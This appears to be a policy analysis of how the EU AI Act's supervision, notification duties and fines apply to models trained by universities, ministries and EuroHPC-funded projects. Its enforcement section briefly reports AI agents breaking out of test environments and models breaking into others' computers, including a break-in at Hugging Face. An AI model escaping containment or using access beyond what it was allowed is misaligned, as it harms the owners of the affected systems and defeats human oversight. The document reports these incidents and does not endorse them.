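The Act has no separate procedure for models trained with public money or on public machines, so on paper the AI Office would supervise the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in the same way as OpenAI. When a university's or start-up's model falls under the Act, the Office can demand documents, test the model and fine the organisation. Outsiders can learn very little about a model that never leaves a defence ministry.

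### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52, as amended, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, after its model reaches 10^25 operations or after it becomes known that the model will reach that threshold. Providers can often give notice before training ends because, according to Recital 112, developers plan large training runs and reserve computing time in advance, so they can usually predict the total.

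On a public supercomputer, it could be unusually easy to date when a team knew its model would pass 10^25 floating-point operations. The team applies for a fixed number of hours, describes what it wants to train and receives a written award. If the application describes a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, simple arithmetic shows that the run will pass the threshold. The Commission could argue that the two-week notification period began when the team received the hours it needed. The team could reply that plans change and that some projects never use their full allocation, but notifying before the main training run starts would be safer.

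If a provider does not notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, the Commission can still designate the model as such when it finds out about it, and can fine the provider for failing to notify.

Providers of lower-tier models have no equivalent duty, so the universities in Case A don't have to register their model or tell the AI Office that it exists.

### Open-source relief and how a provider can lose it

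Article 53(2) exempts open-source providers from two of the four basic duties: preparing technical documentation and informing companies that build on the model. Article 91 still lets the AI Office request any additional information it needs to check compliance. A university that kept no training records because it thought it was exempt might have to reconstruct them, perhaps after the doctoral students who ran the training had left.

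The relief ends when a model enters the upper tier. Suppose a consortium publishes a model that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, then uses a new grant to continue training it, bringing the total above 10^25. The consortium would then have to document the whole model, including work done before this duty applied. The same could happen to a smaller model if the Commission designated it because of its reach or abilities.

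The copyright policy and the public summary of training content remain compulsory in both tiers. The AI Office's template for the summary covers the main datasets, data scraped from websites, any user or synthetic data, and the measures for respecting copyright opt-outs. For scraped data, the provider must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them, though smaller companies can list fewer. Scientific papers on public models often describe the training data in some detail, but a table of languages and token counts would not satisfy the template.

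### What public developers have done so far

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories to the full code, plus xAI for the safety and security chapter only. All the large signatories are companies. The list includes none of the universities or supercomputing centres behind the best-known EuroHPC models, such as Sapienza University and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. It also omits the company Tilde and the partners that EuroLLM names on its website, such as the University of Edinburgh and Técnico Lisboa.

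Two signatories have a connection to public compute. Mistral AI used Leonardo for an early model, and Domyn leads the EUROPA consortium. If Domyn is the provider of EUROPA's model, the most ambitious model yet planned for EuroHPC machines will come from a signatory.

The code is voluntary, so the other developers broke no rule by not signing it. Some may believe that their releases are not commercial and that the Act's model duties don't apply to them. They may also have thought the code was meant for others. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the most advanced models as the work of "a handful of companies". But a covered provider that hasn't signed can't cite commitments under the code when the Commission sets a fine.

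It is less clear which public developers have published a training summary in the official format. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre have published one for Apertus, an open model they released in September 2025. Apertus was not trained on a EuroHPC machine, but its summary shows that a public research group can produce one.

Several of the EuroHPC models still have time to comply. EuroLLM-9B came out in December 2024, before the duties began to apply in August 2025, so its provider has until August 2027. TildeOpen came out in September 2025, so Tilde needed a summary of the model's training content at release.

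### The powers of the AI Office

The Commission exercises its powers over model providers through the AI Office. Most of them are in Articles 88 to 94.

| Provision | Power or right | Possible effect on a public developer |
|---|---|---|
| Article 88 | Only the Commission enforces the model rules | A national regulator has to ask the Commission to act |
| Article 89 | The AI Office monitors providers and accepts complaints from companies that build on their models | A start-up can complain about a university's model |
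| Article 90 | The scientific panel can send the Office a formal alert | An alert can draw attention to an undeclared model |
| Article 91 | The Commission can request documents and information | A coordinator may have to collect its partners' records |
| Article 92 | The Commission can evaluate a model | The developer may need computing time to run it |
| Article 93 | The Commission can demand compliance or risk reduction, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The developer may have to take down its weights |
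| Article 94 | Providers have procedural rights | The developer can respond before a decision |
| Article 101 | The Commission can fine providers | A public body may have to pay from its budget |

The Commission normally evaluates a model only if a request for information did not produce enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't see which tests the evaluators run.

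The Commission may also set a minimum response speed for the model. A company that already serves millions of users can easily meet this requirement, but a laboratory whose EuroHPC allocation has ended may not have a machine large enough to run its model. It would have to find new computing time or give the weights to the Commission, which would run the tests.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

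These orders would have less effect on the open models that public developers usually publish. The Commission can make a university remove its weights from a repository, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The best time to act is therefore before release, but that is also when the developer has its strongest defence, the pre-market exclusion.

A fining case starts with preliminary findings, and the provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission has up to five years after the infringement ended to impose a fine. Each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. Many research grants are shorter than that, so a coordinator could face a case after its consortium has dissolved.

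### Whether a public body can be fined, and how much

Article 101 lets the Commission fine "providers" and makes no exception for public bodies. The definition of "provider" on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* page includes any "public authority, agency or other body". By contrast, Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, lets each member state decide how far national regulators may fine its public authorities. This difference suggests that the legislators chose not to protect public bodies that provide models.

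The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. A public laboratory without turnover therefore faces a maximum of €15 million, as does any company with a turnover below €500 million, including the start-up in Case B. Article 99 gives small companies the lower of its two limits, but Article 101 has no such rule.

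For a large university, the maximum fine depends on what counts as turnover. If the Commission counted all of a university's €1 billion income, the maximum would be €30 million. The university would argue that government grants are not turnover. That seems right in ordinary usage, but the Act does not define the word.

A fine would probably be much lower than the maximum. The Commission must set a proportionate amount, considering how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. It can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If a cooperative university is late in publishing its training summary, requiring it to publish under Article 93 would make more sense than fining it.

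Collecting a fine from a ministry could be difficult. Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes the Commission's financial penalties directly enforceable against "persons other than States". A university or agency with its own legal personality can normally count as one, but a ministry is usually part of the state. If a ministry refused to pay, the Commission might have to bring an infringement case against the member state, which could take years.

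### When an EU institution develops the model

In July 2026, the European Commission's translation department published a language model, the EU Institutional LLM, which covers all 24 official EU languages, according to Slator (2026). It builds on Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and already powers eSummary, the Commission's document-summarising service. The licence lets people reuse and modify the model, but only legal entities based in the EU can access it.

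The translation department trained the model further on text from the EU institutions. It used three EuroHPC machines during the project, according to the European Commission, and partnered with DG CONNECT, the department that contains the AI Office. EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale* lists an award of 50,000 node hours on Leonardo between July 2024 and July 2025.

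Whether this makes the Commission a provider depends partly on the one-third rule for modified models. Leonardo's nodes have four Nvidia A100 chips each, so the award equals 200,000 chip-hours. At 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision, that would be about 7.9 × 10^22 operations, more than twice the threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 that applies when nobody can estimate the original model's compute.

Outsiders can probably estimate the Leonardo award's share of the compute used to train Mixtral 8x7B. The model uses about 13 billion parameters for each token, so the award would exceed a third of its training compute only if Mistral had trained it on fewer than about 3 trillion tokens. Mistral has not published the token count. It also may not have spent the whole award on the model it released, and it used other machines. Mistral could settle the matter by publishing its own calculation.

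If the Commission is a provider, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) would seem the natural body to supervise it. The EDPS is independent of the Commission, and Articles 70(9) and 74(9) make it the supervisor of EU institutions that fall within the Act. *AI Act Preparedness at EDPS & EUIs* (Parisini, 2025), written by a member of the EDPS's AI unit, describes it as the "sole AI competent authority" for those institutions.

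That description is probably too broad for models. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers over model providers and makes no exception for EU institutions. *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (EDPS, 2026) also describes the EDPS's new role as supervising AI systems. The EDPS could therefore examine eSummary, while the AI Office would be responsible for the model behind it.

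The penalties differ too. Under Article 100, the EDPS can fine an EU institution up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 when a system breaks other rules. A fine under Article 101 could be much larger, but if the Commission were the model's provider, it would have to fine itself and the money would stay in the EU budget. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking has its own legal personality, so the Commission could fine it as a separate body if it released a model.

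The EDPS would also struggle to take on more work. It already must supervise about 80 institutions and bodies, and a voluntary survey in 2025 found that they were using or developing more than a hundred AI systems. It lists getting enough staff and technical infrastructure among its main challenges.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office's known enforcement work has focused on the largest private developers. Constantin reported that, according to EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, the Office's first requests, in August, covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

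The Commission took a sharper tone in September, after several AI agents had broken out of test environments. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, asking among other things whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the replies and had not opened formal proceedings. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

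That argument also matters to public laboratories. If the Commission can punish poor risk assessment during OpenAI's internal research, it could apply the same reasoning to an experiment on JUPITER. The cases would still differ if the laboratory, unlike OpenAI, had no other model on the market.

No known case concerns a university or another public developer. The Office's limited staff may be one reason. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. A team that small can reasonably start with the companies whose models have already broken into other people's computers, so it may be a long time before the Office contacts a university about an incomplete copyright policy.

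### The Commission as funder and supervisor

The Commission represents the EU, which has half the votes, on the EuroHPC governing board. The board selects the gigafactories and sets the terms for the EU's share of their computing time. The Commission also chose EUROPA as the winner of its competition for free compute. If training EUROPA's model takes more than 10^25 operations, the Commission will have to supervise a developer that it chose and whose model it wanted built.

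This could matter most where the Act leaves room for judgement. Suppose EUROPA trained its model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations and argued that the model was less capable than the leading ones. If the Commission agreed, its own flagship project would escape the extra duties. Refusing might delay a release it had promoted as proof of European technological independence, so even honest officials could find it more convenient to agree.

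The gigafactories also put a more general pressure on the Commission to enforce the Act leniently. The Commission hopes to attract about €20 billion of private money to them, and the sites will need customers. A strict reading of the research exclusion, or an early fine for a European start-up, could make developers less willing to train there. The Commission could also be tempted to keep the rules vague, and it has not yet published the guidance on research that developers asked for.

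Leniency towards European projects would also be unfair to their competitors. An American company facing a fine could point to a publicly funded model that had been treated more leniently for the same failure. Even if the Commission had a good reason for the difference, its financial interest would make that reason harder to believe.

The arrangement also has advantages. The Commission can learn about a EuroHPC project before training begins, from an application that describes the model and the computing hours it needs, whereas a regulator normally learns about a model from the company that made it. The Commission's technical staff may also understand large training runs better because colleagues have carried one out.

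Funding gives the Commission leverage that the Act doesn't. EUROPA promised to align its model fully with the AI Act, so the organisers might be able to stop its computing time if it broke that promise. They could do this before release, when the Act's duties are hardest to enforce. A small developer may also worry more about losing computing time than about a fine several years later.

These advantages depend on how the Commission uses its position. Applications for computing time go to the Joint Undertaking, and the Act doesn't require it to pass them to the AI Office. Ordinary allocations may contain no promise to comply with the Act. A threat to stop EUROPA's compute is less credible because carrying it out would stop the Commission's own project. The Office does benefit from better knowledge, but it could have that knowledge without the Commission also choosing the winners.

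There is no evidence so far that the Commission has treated a model it funded leniently. It has had little opportunity to do so, since the EuroHPC models already released are well below the upper threshold and EUROPA has not finished its work. The closest test is the Commission's own model, the EU Institutional LLM. Publishing a training summary and a compute estimate for it would show that the Commission applies the same standards to itself.

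### Safeguards against a conflict of interest

The scientific panel is the main source of outside expertise. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members in June, most of them academics, who serve for two years in a personal capacity. The panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model or to one that belongs in the upper tier. In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before it gained enforcement powers, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025). But it appointed the panel only two months before those powers took effect.

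An alert does not force the Commission to act. The Commission also appoints the panel, and Alessandro Abate, the Office's lead scientific adviser, is listed as a member. The members' published declarations of interest help reveal ties to AI companies, but they are less useful for showing whether an academic would hesitate to criticise the institution that funds much of Europe's research.

The rules for outside evaluators have a similar gap. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check whether the expert shares staff, ownership or resources with a provider, or has had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has carried out evaluations for the Commission before. But the implementing regulation has no rule for cases where the Commission itself has paid for the model.

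The EDPS has been more open about its own double role. It will certify some high-risk systems and then police them, and in its 2026 strategy it acknowledges the difficulties this creates and promises measures to keep the work independent. The Commission could make a similar commitment for models trained with its money, for example by having outside experts evaluate them and excluding officials who work on EuroHPC from the case.

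The Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page shows. It can also raise or lower fines. The Court considered a comparable conflict of interest in *Ziegler* (2013), where a removal company that the Commission had fined for joining a cartel complained that the Commission had been one of the cartel's customers. The Court did not accept that this alone made the Commission biased, partly because the Commission's decision was open to full judicial review.

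That reasoning helps much less when the worry is leniency. Ziegler could go to court because the Commission had fined it. If the Commission is lenient with EUROPA, EUROPA will not appeal, and a competitor can't normally force the Commission to open a case. A company that builds on the model and has complained about it is in a slightly better position, because the Commission must hear it before closing any proceedings that followed from the complaint.

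An independent agency would address the problem more directly. In its June 2023 position on the Act, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but the final Act made it part of the Commission. Parliament's version would mainly have coordinated national authorities, so it was not designed to police model providers as the present Office does.

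A new agency would compete for the same few specialists, and EU case law limits how much discretion the legislators can give it. It would also still get its budget from the EU. The present Office has only 36 people to evaluate models, so splitting it off now could weaken enforcement for a few years. A smaller change would be to give an independent body only the cases in which the Commission is a funder or provider. The EDPS is an obvious candidate to supervise the Commission's own models, if it receives the staff.

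### How the AI Office would learn of an undeclared run

The supervision described so far depends on the Office knowing that the model exists. The Act does not require supercomputer operators or cloud companies to report customers who train large models. Article 91 lets the Commission question the provider of a model, but not the company that rented out the chips. The Commission can ask an operator for help, and may have contractual rights where it is a co-funder.

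The gigafactory terms don't fill this gap. They require screening and monitoring of users, but they don't require anyone to calculate a customer's training compute or send the result to the AI Office. A consortium would notice a customer that used thousands of chips for three months, but it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

Free computing time is easier to trace because the Joint Undertaking publishes many of its awards. The page for the Commission's own model gives the machine, the number of node hours, the dates and the type of AI. An official could search such pages for language models and estimate the compute of each in a few minutes. The Joint Undertaking might not publish awards for security projects, however.

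An annual audit also covers how projects use the EU's share of computing time on EuroHPC machines. A training run of 10^25 operations would normally need almost twice the largest ordinary allocation, so it should stand out in the accounts. But the audit shows only how long a project used the machine, so a very large climate simulation could look much the same.

A developer could also split the computing between suppliers. If it used 4 million chip-hours of EU time and bought another 4 million from a commercial cloud, the audit would show only the EU half, or about 5 × 10^24 operations. An audit of the EU's share would also leave out time that belongs to the host country.

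The audit would also come late. If a laboratory finished training in February 2027, the figures for that year would not be complete until early 2028, many months after the notification deadline. The model might already be in use by then.

The Office therefore depends heavily on people reporting what they know. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with model providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Engineers at a supercomputing centre who help a team set up its training run could probably use it. Companies that build on a model have their own channel, but they can report only models they know about. The general complaint tool covers AI systems, so it is of little use for reporting a suspected secret training run.

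The summer's incidents showed how much the EU relies on voluntary disclosure. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. OpenAI had a reason to explain itself because another company had noticed the attack, but an undeclared training run has no victim to report it.

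The Joint Undertaking could close much of the gap for public compute without a change to the Act. It could ask every applicant to estimate total training compute, including compute from other sources, and grant access only to those who agree to let it share the estimate with the AI Office. Contracts for publicly bought time at the gigafactories could include the same terms. These terms would not cover purely commercial customers unless the EU changed the law.

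### Supervision in Cases A to D

In Case A, the AI Office could easily find the model because the universities have published it. They don't have to notify anyone, and the open-source relief should apply if their licence is permissive enough. The coordinator would need to produce a copyright policy and a training summary. If it had neither, the Office would probably ask for them first, and the maximum fine of €15 million would serve mainly as a warning.

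The start-up in Case B should notify the Commission once it has secured the roughly 19 million chip-hours for its run. Because the model is in the upper tier, the start-up must meet every duty even though it publishes the weights. The start-up would be wise to invite outside testing before release, since the Commission could do little about copies of the weights afterwards. Its free computing time would make the run easy to detect if the Joint Undertaking and the AI Office shared information.

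The ministry in Case C would be much harder to supervise, even if the Act did cover its model. It rents commercial capacity, so audits of the EU's computing time would not cover its use, and the gigafactory has no duty to report it. The ministry would object to requests for information on national-security grounds, and the Commission might have to take the member state to court to collect a fine. The contractor would be easier to supervise, because it is a company and may have other models on the market.

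Supervision in Case D depends most on the laboratory's honesty. The laboratory has published nothing, no customer can complain, and everyone who knows about the model works for the laboratory or the computing centre. If the laboratory used EU computing time, the size of its award would reveal the run to anyone who checked. If it bought commercial time, the Office might learn of the model only from a whistleblower, from a scientific paper or by accident. Writing to the Commission about the run would take little effort and would make a later accusation of deliberate concealment hard to sustain.
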